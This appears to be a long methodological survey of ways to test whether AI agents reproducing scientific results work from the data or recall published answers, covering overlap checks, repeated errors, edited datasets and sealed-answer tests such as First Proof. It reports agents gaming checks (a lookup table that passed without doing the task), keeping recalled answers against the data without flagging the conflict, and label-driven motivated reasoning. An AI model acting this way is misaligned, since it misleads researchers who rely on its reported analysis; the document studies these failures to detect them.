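Claude Opus 5's runs with only the abstract look the most suspicious. The judge flagged all three, their code overlapped with the original more than any other code in the study, and their score was far above what the other agents reached from the abstract. But Opus 5 did even better with the full paper, when its code overlapped less, so it may just be the best of the four at programming. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 82% of the original's performance from the abstract with no sign of recall, which suggests that an agent can do much of this task without remembering the code. The judge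 flagged five of Qwen's six runs, yet Qwen's code barely overlapped with the original and its scores were the lowest.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues call this moderate evidence consistent with memorisation of the oldest tool. For the newest tool, released in September 2025, the overlap never exceeded 0.3%. They say neither check can show how much recall contributed to performance.

A low overlap doesn't rule out recall, because an exact comparison finds only verbatim copying. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes memorisation, in which a model reproduces text almost token for token, from knowledge that survives rewording. An agent with such knowledge could rebuild the original method in its own code and show no overlap. Even copied code can go undetected if the agent changes a variable name every 20 tokens. A tester can make the check less fragile by replacing all variable names with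 a placeholder before comparing.

Two programs that read the same files with the same library will share some lines even if neither was copied. To find out how much overlap to expect, the tester can compare the original with code from people or older models that can't have seen it. In economics, where a script may only load a file, select a sample and run a regression, the overall percentage of matching code probably means little. The tester can learn more from matches that the task doesn't require, such as an odd variable name, an unused line or the same random seed.

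Both checks can also pass a run that didn't do the task. On the newest tool, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about as well as the original in nearly all of its six attempts, and the checks found no recall and no overlapping code. But it had built a lookup table of known examples instead of training a model to produce new ones. This was evident from its outputs, 86% to 98% of which were almost identical to entries in a public database.

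### Repeating the expert's mistakes

In most reproductions, an honest agent and a copying agent report the same number, but they can differ when the published number is wrong. The paper discussed at the beginning prints 0.18, although its code gives 0.12. An agent that works only from the data should report 0.12. If it reports 0.18, it probably copied that number from the paper or remembered it.

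Teachers use the same reasoning when two pupils hand in the same wrong answer. The test doesn't depend on anything the agent writes about its own reasoning, and an honest result is informative too, since an agent that reports 0.12 hasn't copied the 0.18. A tester could run it as follows:

1. Run the original code and list every published value that differs from the output by more than rounding.
2. Work out why each value is wrong, and check by hand what the data actually give.
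3. Fix the list before seeing the agent's results.
4. Give the agent the data without the paper.
5. Count how many of its answers match the published value, the corrected value, or neither.

Fixing the list in advance prevents the tester from picking out coincidences afterwards. If a paper contains 40 wrong values and an agent working independently has a 1% chance of matching each one, it will match at least one about a third of the time (1 − 0.99^40 = 0.33).

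Whether a repeated error suggests copying depends on its cause. If someone swapped two digits while typing a table, the error exists only in the paper, so an agent can't get it from the data or the code. If the error is in the code, an agent that runs the code will reproduce it without copying the paper's result. A code error suggests copying only when the agent writes its own analysis.

Existing benchmarks tend to discard these cases, as SocSci-Repro-Bench did. Its ten tasks with missing data or code can reveal copying much as a misprint does, because an agent that gives the published number can't have computed it.

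### How common usable errors are

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model over 4,452 replication packages (the data and code that accompany published articles) from five leading economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. The count includes appendices and doesn't separate a wrong headline estimate from a small mismatch in a secondary table, so 78% is not the share of articles with a wrong main result. Some flags may also be false alarms.

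Errors in main estimates are probably much rarer. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an automated workflow that reran up to three main regressions from each of 92 studies. It succeeded for 87% of them, and the failures came from incomplete materials. Where the materials were available, it reproduced the benchmark coefficients exactly. But this sample was favourable, since researchers had already checked at least one coefficient by hand in 67 of the studies. A tester will probably find more errors in sample sizes, standard errors and subgroup estimates than in the number in the abstract.

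Fragile results could also help reveal copying, even when the published number is correct. Schwartz and colleagues tested 1,908 articles and found that removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100% in 963 of them. An agent that has to build its own sample is unlikely to reproduce such an estimate exactly unless it makes the same choices as the original researchers. An exact match therefore deserves a closer look, especially if the methods description doesn't specify those choices.

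Well-known errors make poor tests of copying, and an obscure error that nobody has corrected is much more useful. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) cites Reinhart and Rogoff's 2010 paper on public debt as an influential paper in which replication found problems. The 2010 paper reported average growth of −0.1% a year for advanced economies with debt above 90% of GDP, and Herndon, Ash and Pollin later calculated 2.2%. Both numbers probably appear many times in a model's training data, so an agent that gives 2.2% may be repeating the published correction. Part of the gap also comes from how the two teams weighted countries, which is a choice of method rather than a misprint.

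### When an honest agent makes the same mistake

Suppose a table in a paper has three misprinted values. An agent that derives its results has a 0.01 chance of reporting each misprinted value, perhaps because its own mistakes could land on any of a hundred nearby values. If the three errors are independent, the chance of reporting all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. An agent that copies the table will report all three almost every time, so matching all three is about a million times as likely from copying as from derivation.

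This figure collapses if the errors have a common cause. Suppose the dataset records a missing income as 99999, the expert's code treated that as a real income, and three estimates came out wrong as a result. An agent that writes its own code and overlooks the same thing will get all three wrong values without having seen the paper. If the chance of this slip is q, the chance of a triple match from an honest agent is

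q + (1 − q) × 0.01³.

With q = 0.05, this is about 0.05, and the evidence for copying falls from a million to one to about 20 to one. Adding more values with the same cause barely helps, because the ratio can never exceed 1/q. Even a shared trap that catches only one honest agent in a thousand limits the ratio to a thousand to one. A tester who quotes the one-in-a-million figure is claiming to have ruled out such traps almost completely.

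Unlabelled missing values can easily lead an expert and an agent to make the same mistake independently. So can a default setting in a statistics package, an ambiguous variable name, or a merge that silently duplicates rows. Models are also likely to share some of these mistakes with the experts whose code and textbooks they learned from. Three shared typing errors in separate tables are much safer evidence of copying, though they could still have a common cause if, say, the paper includes results pasted from an earlier draft and the agent's folder contains that draft's output.

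The tester can estimate q by giving the same data and instructions to analysts who can't know the paper, such as students who haven't read it or a model whose training ended before it appeared. If the mistake appears in none of 20 runs, q could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, which supports a ratio of only about seven to one. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without the mistake.

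An agent can pass this test and still be relying on memory. If it remembers only that the treatment worked, it will not repeat a misprinted coefficient, but it could try several regressions, stop at the first one with a positive effect, and report a number that follows correctly from the data.

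## Changing the data to see whether the conclusion follows

An agent that uses a remembered result to choose between regressions may leave no sign of this in its transcript, code or errors. A tester can still detect the problem by altering the data so that they no longer support the published answer, then running the agent again. If the agent still reports the published answer, it didn't get that answer from the data.

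### Why one run can't settle the question

Zhang and Li prove that nobody can establish from a single run that the agent's answer depended on the evidence. Suppose an agent loads a dataset, fits a regression, gets 0.18 and reports 0.18. This run could have come from an agent that reports whatever its regression gives, or from one that reports 0.18 regardless. If the tester changes the data so that the regression gives −0.18, the first agent will report −0.18 and the second will still report 0.18. Anyone who has only the original run sees identical records for both agents and has to judge them alike, so the judgement must be wrong for one of them.

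The proof applies to human readers and judge models, however detailed the transcript is. It rules out certainty, but an agent's admission that it remembers the paper still counts as evidence. Altered data can't give certainty either, because an agent could follow the data in every file the tester tried and report 0.18 for all the others. They are still more informative than the transcript, because the two agents would behave differently on altered data. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of experiment to test explanations of why models behave as they do.

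### Three ways to edit the data

Zhang and Li's procedure has five steps:

1. Before any runs, choose a reference statistic that decides the question. To find which gene identifies endothelial cells, they took each candidate gene's average activity in those cells minus its average in all other cells.
2. Make three edited versions of the dataset. A null edit keeps the support for the published answer, for instance by shuffling the order of the cells and renaming the donors. A withdrawal edit removes the support, in this case by deleting PECAM1. A reversal edit makes the data support a different answer. Zhang and Li swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, which normally marks a type of muscle cell, so that PAX7 had the pattern of an endothelial marker.
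3. Recompute the statistic on every file, including any raw copy of the data, to confirm that each edit did what it should.
4. Remove traces of the editing. During development, an agent discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file. The datasets also came with precomputed summaries that still showed the original pattern. Zhang and Li therefore passed every version, including the original, through one program that deleted the summaries and wrote the files in a standard form.
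5. Run the agent on each version in a new, isolated folder with the same prompt, so that it can't compare versions.

### The edits on a simple regression

Suppose a study randomly assigned half of 1,000 workers to a training course, then regressed the log of their later wages on training and a few background variables. The training coefficient, 0.18 with a standard error of 0.05, can serve as the reference statistic.

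| Version | Edit | Coefficient | What an agent that follows the data reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.18 | Training raised wages |
| Null | Shuffle the rows and give workers new ID numbers | 0.18 | Training raised wages |
| Withdrawal | Delete every worker who had no training | Undefined | The data can't answer the question |
| Reversal | Subtract 0.36 from the log wage of every trained worker | −0.18 | Training lowered wages |

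Subtracting 0.36 from every trained worker's log wage changes the training coefficient from 0.18 to exactly −0.18 and leaves the other coefficients and the standard errors unchanged. If the file also has a column of wages in pounds, the tester must multiply the trained workers' entries by e^−0.36 (about 0.70), or the agent may find the old result there. Swapping the labels "trained" and "untrained" would also give −0.18, but a column recording how many sessions each worker attended would reveal the swap.

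A tester might try to withdraw the evidence by scrambling the training column, so that it no longer has anything to do with wages. The coefficient would then be close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.10. These data count against an effect of 0.18 rather than leaving the question open, so an agent that reports no clear effect has read them correctly. Zhang and Li scrambled the data in two synthetic genetics problems, and the Claude agents fitted a model, reported an estimate near zero and never said that the signal was missing. That response seems defensible, so it is better to delete the comparison group than to scramble the data.

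A tester can also use scrambled data to measure how far an agent's preferences can move an estimate when there is no effect to find. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave Claude agents survey data on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Some agents had instructions describing a pro-immigration analyst, and others had instructions describing an anti-immigration one. Each agent fitted 100 regressions and chose one to report. On the real data, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020. After the researchers randomly broke the link between immigration and welfare attitudes, the groups still differed by 0.008, in the direction of their assigned beliefs. Because these agents were assigned beliefs, the result doesn't show how far an ordinary agent would drift, but a tester could run the same check on an agent that has seen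 the published answer.

### Scoring the responses

Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of runs in which the agent does all of the following:

- gives the correct answer on the original data
- changes its answer, or says that the data are insufficient, when the evidence is withdrawn
- gives the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed.

Zhang and Li match each run on the original data with a run on each edited version, then sort the correct runs by how the agent responded. On the PECAM1 question, all 16 runs were correct on the original data, and they fell into three patterns:

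| Pattern | After withdrawal | After reversal | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | Changes its answer or says the data are insufficient | Follows the data | 3 |
| Eliminated | Keeps the published answer | Follows the data | 2 |
| Recalled | Keeps the published answer | Keeps the published answer | 11 |

Evidence-grounded accuracy on this question was therefore 3 out of 16. On other questions, some runs fit none of these patterns, for example because the agent reacted to the withdrawal but kept the published answer after the reversal.

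The eliminated pattern arises because an agent can still use the data on the other three genes to rule them out after PECAM1 is deleted. This can't easily happen when the answer is a number, because the agent has no list of options to rule out.

These names describe behaviour, as Zhang and Li stress, and don't show what happened inside the model. The label "recalled" covers informed guessing as well as recall.

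Inconsistency also lowers evidence-grounded accuracy. An agent that always works from the data but makes mistakes 30% of the time would score about 49% (0.7 × 0.7), even if it always noticed missing evidence. The tester should therefore run the agent twice on the unchanged data to see how often it gives the same answer. The Claude agents did so in 98% of such pairs, and in 98% of pairs where one version had a null edit, so inconsistency explains little of their result.

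An agent can follow the evidence and still get the number wrong. In one synthetic genetics problem, the true difference between cases and controls was 2.40, and Claude Opus 5.5 estimated 1.87. When Zhang and Li swapped the cases and controls, it reported −1.87, the correct reversal of its first answer, but the official grader gave it zero both times. In the wage study, an agent that uses other control variables and gets 0.15 on the original data should get −0.21 after the reversal. Checking the change between the two answers gives the agent credit for following the data, whichever variables it chose.

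### Results on 18 single-cell questions

Zhang and Li took their questions from BAISBench, a set of 193 multiple-choice questions based on published single-cell studies. They kept the 22 that a single statistic could decide, then dropped four because the original data didn't support the official answer. This left 18 questions from 13 studies. Each agent ran three times on every version, except Biomni, a biomedical agent, which ran once.

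| Agent | Score with data | Score without data | Score after withdrawal | Runs that followed the reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |
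| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | Not tested | 72% | 67% | 39% |

The Claude agents' averages of 95%, 83% and 41% come from the first three rows. Evidence-grounded accuracy is higher than the 12-point gap between the scores with and without data because an agent that can answer correctly without the data may still check that answer against the data and revise it. A tester who had only those two scores could therefore underestimate how many answers the data mattered for.

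Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to which agent follows the evidence. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered everything correctly but had the two lowest scores for evidence-grounded accuracy, while Haiku 4.5 made the most mistakes and had the highest score. This inverse relationship isn't statistically significant with only six agents. Part of Haiku's lead also came from changing its answer after a withdrawal without saying that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required agents to state explicitly that something was missing, every agent's score fell to between 17% and 28%.

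The multiple-choice format explains many of the failures after a withdrawal. In 35% of runs after a withdrawal, the Claude agents said the data were insufficient to answer the question, but they still chose the published answer in 84% of these cases because they had to choose something. Zhang and Li repeated the experiment with an extra option for insufficient data. The agents never chose it on the original data but chose it in 57% of runs after a withdrawal, which cut their score for the published answer from 77% to 31%. After a reversal, when the data support one of the options, the extra option lowered that score only from 30% to 21%. Reversals are therefore the better test when the agent has to pick from a list.

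All these figures are uncertain. Opus 5.5 followed 59% of reversals, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 80%. The questions are also unusual, because Zhang and Li could use only questions that a single statistic can settle. Two of the 18 questions allow a second reasonable analysis, and excluding them raises the share of reversals that the Claude agents followed from 61% to 65%.

### Hiding the names

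An agent might not change its conclusion when the evidence is reversed, either because it can't analyse the data well enough or because it gives prior knowledge more weight than its analysis. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, both in the data and in the questions. The evidence stayed the same, but the agents could no longer use prior knowledge about each gene.

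| Claude agents, ten questions | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Score without data | 87% | 27% |
| Score with data | 94% | 91% |
| Runs that followed the reversal | 58% | 93% |
| Score for the published answer after reversal | 36% | 4% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents scored 91% when the names were hidden and they had to rely mostly on the data, so they could do the analysis. Prior knowledge is therefore the likely reason they ignored so many reversals when the names were visible. Hiding the names also removes other cues, so Zhang and Li don't claim that prior knowledge is the only explanation. One comparison doesn't support the prior-knowledge explanation, because strong prior knowledge should have made agents follow fewer reversals on questions they had answered correctly without data, but they followed 62% on those questions and 57% on the others.

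These results show how much an agent's agreement reveals about a dataset. With names visible, the agents' score for the published answer was 94% when the data supported it and 36% when the data contradicted it, a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. With names hidden, the scores were 91% and 4%, a ratio of about 23. Someone who thought it equally likely that the data did or didn't support the published answer should be about 72% confident after a match in the first case and 96% in the second. (These figures are approximate because the scoring allows half marks.)

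Even with names hidden, the models could answer one of the ten questions correctly 80% of the time without data, because they recognised the study from its background description.

### What scores and judges reward

The benchmark's official score always compares the agent's choice with the original answer, so after a reversal it gives credit only to agents that ignore the data. This is expected, because the score wasn't designed for edited data. But Zhang and Li also tested judge models, which read a shortened transcript and could have detected that the agent's analysis contradicted its answer.

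The judges did no better when Zhang and Li compared runs that followed a reversal in the data with runs that didn't. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the higher score to the run that followed the data only 12% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol only 10% (counting ties as half). Both judges had the original answer and graded against it. The rates rose to 83% and 73% when their instructions added that matching this answer was not enough and that answers unsupported by the agent's own analysis must score low. A tester who uses a judge should include such an instruction and replace the published answer with the one the reference statistic now supports.

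### Reversing ecological patterns

In *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026) altered data to test DiscoPER, a system that looks for patterns without being given a question. It proposes hypotheses about a dataset and writes code to test them. DiscoPER had rediscovered eight of nine published patterns in 800 wildlife observations, but its underlying model could already have learned those patterns in training. The researchers therefore changed five well-known ecological relationships in the dataset to create iNatDisco-800-CF. Fungi normally fruit in autumn, for example, but 77% of the fungal observations in the altered data fall in spring. The researchers call all five changes reversals, but one only removes the northward movement of birds in spring.

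DiscoPER kept proposing hypotheses from the model's general knowledge, such as fungi peaking in autumn. It rejected those that the altered data didn't support, and the discoveries it accepted followed the new patterns. This is good evidence that the whole system follows the data but weak evidence that the model does, because DiscoPER accepts a hypothesis only if it passes a statistical test on two separate parts of the data. That rule would reject the autumn hypothesis however likely the model rated it. Zhao and colleagues don't say how many of the five altered patterns the system found. That number would have shown whether the model proposed hypotheses beyond those its general knowledge suggested.

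Their edits also left the photographs unchanged. A picture of a mushroom among fallen leaves might now be dated April, so an agent that examined the pictures could have good reason to doubt the table. Following Zhang and Li's rule of editing every copy of the evidence would prevent this, but it would be difficult to alter hundreds of photographs convincingly.

### Keeping the numbers and changing the labels

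*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) instead kept the numbers the same and changed their labels. An agent that relied only on the numbers would reach the same conclusion whatever the label. In the medical task, agents analysed 20,000 synthetic health records to decide whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The exposure was labelled alcohol use, COVID-19 vaccination or "exposure X". The other two tasks concerned election fraud and the likely outcome of a military conflict. Four agents did all three tasks under three labels, with ten versions of each dataset and five runs of each combination, for a total of 1,800 runs.

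In the main medical data, the exposure raises the risk of cancer. A correct analysis gives an odds ratio of 1.8 to 1.9, but an analyst who adjusts for doctor's visits and medication recorded after the exposure will get a smaller effect or none. Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the exposure was harmful 84 percentage points more often when it was labeled alcohol than when it was labeled vaccination. The gap was 70 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 88 for GLM-5.2, while GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions hardly changed. In additional runs on data where the exposure has no effect, the gap was 24 points for Claude, 44 for Gemini and 56 for GLM. The effects in the other two tasks were in the same direction but generally smaller.

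More precise instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it. Yang told GLM-5.2 to estimate the total causal effect, and its gap fell from 88 points to 72. When the materials also made clear that the visits and medication came after the exposure, the gap fell to 54.

Relabelling is easier than editing numbers, because the tester has no statistic to reverse and no raw copies to correct. In the wage study, the tester could rename the training column "exposure X", or give it the name of something the model would predict lowers wages. But a changed conclusion doesn't show which version the agent got right, or whether it was relying on the published study or only on general beliefs. Yang could identify the errors because the data were synthetic. With real data, relabelling works best alongside a reversal, as in the experiment with hidden gene names.

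### When a scientist should distrust the data

A good scientist doesn't accept every surprising result. Suppose a biologist is 99.9% sure that PECAM1 rather than PAX7 marks endothelial cells, and knows that about one file in a hundred has its gene labels mixed up. If a dataset points to PAX7, the odds that PECAM1 is still the right answer are 999 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 10 to 1, so the biologist should keep the old answer and suspect the file. In Zhang and Li's experiment, the file was wrong. They also asked which marker "was used" to identify the cells, which an agent could fairly take to mean the marker the original researchers used.

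Some agents did respond like this biologist. One question concerned the gene RHO, which is normally active in the eye's rod cells. Zhang and Li had moved its activity to the cone cells in the data. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed this, wrote that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated", and said that it was answering from known biology. That is a reasonable report, and it seems harsh to count it as a failure under evidence-grounded accuracy.

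Zhang and Li report that most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict between the data and the answer. A scientist who distrusts a file should say so, because otherwise the reader will think that the data confirmed the conclusion. The agents did hint at the problem, since they claimed full support from the data in only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal. But a reader who sees "partial support" can't tell that the data pointed to another gene.

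If agents kept the old answer mainly because they had good reason to distrust the changed data, they should have followed nearly all the reversals that contradict no established biology, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. They followed 67% of these, only slightly more than the 61% for all reversals. This comparison rests on a few questions, so it is suggestive at best.

Yang's experiment is stronger evidence because it shows what the agents did with an unwelcome result. Someone who doubts that vaccines cause cancer can still run the right regression, report an odds ratio of 1.8, and explain why it is probably wrong, but Claude Opus 4.8 tended to change the regression. When the data contained a real effect, it preferred an analysis that adjusted for the later visits and medication in 66% of vaccination runs and 6% of alcohol runs. After first fitting the correct model, it also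 ran about four times as many further commands when the label was vaccination.

Two agents reversed their preference in the data with no real effect, where this adjustment creates a false sign of harm. Gemini preferred the adjusted analysis in 12% of alcohol runs and GLM-5.2 in 20%, and neither did so in any vaccination run. An agent with a legitimate reason to treat the two exposures differently, such as a belief that vaccination and alcohol affect doctor's visits in different ways, should have kept the same preference when the data changed. Yang calls the reversal suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the analyst searches for a result that fits an existing belief.

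A tester can allow for reasonable distrust of the edited data in two ways. The first is to ask the agent to state separately what the supplied data show and what it concludes overall. An agent that reports −0.18 from the edited wage data and adds that there may be a coding error has passed the test, even if it still concludes that training raises wages. The second is to change the result to something equally plausible. Adding 0.13 to the trained workers' log wages moves the coefficient from 0.18 to 0.31. Nothing in economics rules out 0.31, so established knowledge wouldn't justify still reporting 0.18. This kind of edit needs more runs, because Kohler and colleagues found that rerunning the same agent can shift a coefficient by a similar amount.

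### Judgements based on documents

Many expert conclusions come from reading documents. The tester then has no coefficient to reverse, but can change a decisive fact. In a medical example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a question asks for the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner, and the edit changes the patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg. The dose depends on weight, so the answer should change. In a different question, an edit changes a 24-year-old man with diarrhoea to a woman of the same age, and the answer stays the same.

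Suppose an investigator reads a file on a warehouse fire and concludes that a faulty battery charger started it, mainly because a log shows that the charger was on all night. A tester could adapt the method as follows:

1. Ask the investigator which facts decided the conclusion and what would have changed it.
2. Make a null edit by changing the warehouse manager's name, a withdrawal edit by removing the log, and a reversal edit by having the log show that someone unplugged the charger two days earlier and that a heater was on instead.
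3. Carry each change through the whole file. If a witness statement, a photo caption or the table of contents still mentions the charger running, the agent has conflicting evidence.
4. Give the versions to specialists who don't know the published conclusion, and ask what each one supports. Their judgement takes the place of the reference statistic, so the tester should discard any version on which they disagree.
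5. Run the agent afresh on each version, and allow it to answer that the file doesn't settle the cause.

The tester should also run the agent without the documents. *MedMeta* (2026) contains a suitable prompt, in which a model receives only the title of a medical meta-analysis and has to give the most likely conclusion.

Legal researchers have made such null edits. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) describes changing legally irrelevant facts in court cases, such as the sex of a party, and submitting each version as a separate query so that the model can't compare them. Changing a name or sex doesn't test whether an agent becomes less certain just because a file is shorter. In *PROSE* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues addressed this by also removing inessential details from criminal cases while leaving enough evidence to support the charge.

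Wang and colleagues' main dataset has 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases. The cases in each pair are nearly identical except for one decisive condition, so the facts establish the charge in only one of them. Two small open models trained on such pairs scored almost 99% on new pairs. The researchers then tested the models on cases in which the decisive evidence was missing or the file contained only the accusation. The models still classified the charge as established between 94% and 97% of the time. They had apparently learned to spot the kind of edit used in the pairs, but not to check whether the evidence was sufficient. A tester should therefore use several kinds of edit, and be cautious about an agent whose developer trained it on a published set of edited cases.

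Evaluators can also edit the facts that the agent says were decisive. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports a test of language models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers changed the patient's record so that the model's stated reasons no longer held, then asked again. The best system changed its decision in 65.0% of cases and the worst in 26.6%. Asking one system to list every change that would make the patient eligible raised its rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%.

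Those rates probably understate how often the stated reasons mattered. A language model made the edits, and a clinician who checked a sample judged only about 80% of them valid. If the invalid edits gave the systems no good reason to change their decisions, even a perfect system would have scored about 80%. The best system's 65% would then correspond to roughly 81% of the valid cases (0.65 / 0.8). The patient records were synthetic, and most of the tests used GPT-4.1, an older model.

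## Testing on results that experts have not yet published

A tester can give the agent genuine data and compare its conclusion with a result that the experts keep unpublished until the agent has committed to an answer. If the result has never left the research team, the agent can't recall or retrieve it. The tester can therefore allow web searches, which would spoil a test on a recently published paper. Using genuine data also avoids the problem with altered files, which an agent may have good reason to distrust.

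### Sealing and opening the answer

Suppose a team has just finished a study of a training course and hasn't shown anyone a draft. The test could run as follows:

1. The experts write down their conclusion, their estimate and the closest published work. They agree with the tester on what will count as a match.
2. They publish a cryptographic fingerprint of this document, or lodge the document with a third party such as a journal editor.
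3. The tester gives the agent the data, the codebook and the question.
4. The agent commits to an answer, and the tester publishes a fingerprint of the answer and the transcript.
5. Both sides release their documents, and someone who doesn't know which is the agent's compares them.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. So if the released file gives the published string, the answer hasn't changed since the string was published.

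A short answer can be guessed from its fingerprint. If the sealed file contained only "0.18", anyone could compute the fingerprint of every two-decimal number between −1.00 and 1.00 and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this. The experts should also publish only one fingerprint per question, because a team that had sealed both "wages rose" and "wages fell" could reveal whichever file agreed with the agent.

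A fingerprint doesn't prove that the experts kept the answer secret. If they did keep it secret, the chance of copying (c in the formula for the likelihood ratio) is close to zero. The agent could still guess the answer or make the same mistake as the experts.

### First Proof

The best-documented sealed tests are in mathematics. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less, and believed the answers had never appeared online, in a talk or in any other public forum. They posted the answers in encrypted form in early February and released them about a week later. In the meantime, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, including one that searched the web.

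Mathematics suits this kind of test because a proof is right or wrong regardless of the experts' sealed solution. In a data analysis, the agent's answer is marked against the sealed one, which may itself be wrong.

The organisers tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that only the proofs for questions 9 and 10 were correct. Both questions turned out to be closely related to published work. Question 9 extends a theorem that its author, Joe Kileel, had published with two colleagues in 2024. For question 10, the AI's method was faster than the one in the sealed answer by the question's author, Tammy Kolda, but she then searched the web and found the main idea in an existing paper. Question 1 had leaked because its author, Martin Hairer, had a brief sketch of the proof on his homepage.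 GPT-5.2 Pro cited the sketch as if it were a detailed proof.

### The dispute over human help

OpenAI and Google also entered unreleased systems, which they ran themselves. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of its model's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. The company was initially confident in a sixth but later changed its assessment. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising, asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented on them, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. The company acknowledged that this process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

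According to Howlett, the rules barred human mathematical input or prodding. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI" once people were involved.

A person who chooses among a model's attempts can greatly raise its success rate without supplying any mathematical ideas. If a model has a 20% chance of proving a result on each independent attempt, a mathematician who can recognise a correct proof has a 67% chance of finding one among five attempts (1 − 0.8^5).

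Google's agent, Aletheia, appeared to solve six problems, though experts disagreed about one of them. In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Howlett (2026) quotes Google's claim of "absolutely no human intervention", which outsiders couldn't check. Together, the two companies' systems at least partly solved eight problems, while public models had solved three. Howlett says the gap could come from better unreleased models, better software around the models or undisclosed human input. Sealing the answers keeps them secret but doesn't record how the agent reached its own, so it can't show which explanation is right.

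### Later rounds

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran the tests themselves. They accepted only publicly available models, or software that calls such models. They started each system on a fresh rented machine, gave it the ten problems in one file and allowed it 24 hours with no further interaction. About 30 expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

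ProofCouncil did best, passing on six problems. It is software built by a mostly academic team, and it calls several companies' models. GPT-5.5 Pro, used on its own, and a system from UCLA each passed on five, and a system from Princeton passed on one.

The third round, in October 2026, gave negative marks for wrong answers. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores as four for MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege and zero for Humanize, which uses an open-weight model. Siege submitted nothing on five problems.

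| Results published | Who ran the systems | Best system | Problems solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Participants | Aletheia, about 6 of 10 | About 8 |
| June 2026 | Organisers | ProofCouncil, 6 of 10 | 7 |
| October 2026 | Organisers | ProofCouncil, 9 of 10 | 10 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because each round used new problems and the maximum length of the human proofs rose from about five pages to eight and then twelve. But the October result is strong evidence that AI systems can now prove results whose proofs are not public, without a human choosing among their attempts. It doesn't show how much the systems depend on similar published proofs.

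### Google's AI co-scientist and the Penadés group

A less formal sealed test in biology attracted a lot of attention in early 2025. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent years studying how genetic elements called cf-PICIs spread between species of bacteria. These stretches of DNA travel from one bacterium to another inside virus-like particles. They make the particle's shell themselves but take its tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter. Penadés's group had found that cf-PICIs can use tails from different phages, which lets them enter different species.

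The group had not published this explanation. Slashdot's *AI Cracks Superbug Problem In Two Days That Took Scientists Years*, quoting the BBC, says that nobody in the team had shared the findings. Penadés put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system of agents that propose, criticise and rank research hypotheses, and it had an answer two days later. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the mechanism the laboratory had confirmed by experiment.

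Critics objected that published work had supplied much of the answer. The system had been given the group's 2023 paper on how this family of elements steals phage tails to spread in nature. A reader who knows that the elements steal tails, and that tails determine the host, could easily suggest that they steal tails from a variety of phages. Penadés accepts that everything was already published, "but in different bits", and credits the system with putting the pieces together.

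A good reply to this objection is that the next step wasn't obvious even to the people who knew the subject best. Penadés's group wrote the 2023 paper but didn't take that step at the time. They thought that an element could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell, and they discovered later that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell.

But the system may have reached the right answer because it overlooked the supposed limitation that had held the humans back, without having any reason to think the limitation was false. An evaluator can't distinguish this from real insight by the match alone, but might be able to if the system's intermediate output shows it considering the limitation and giving a reason to reject it.

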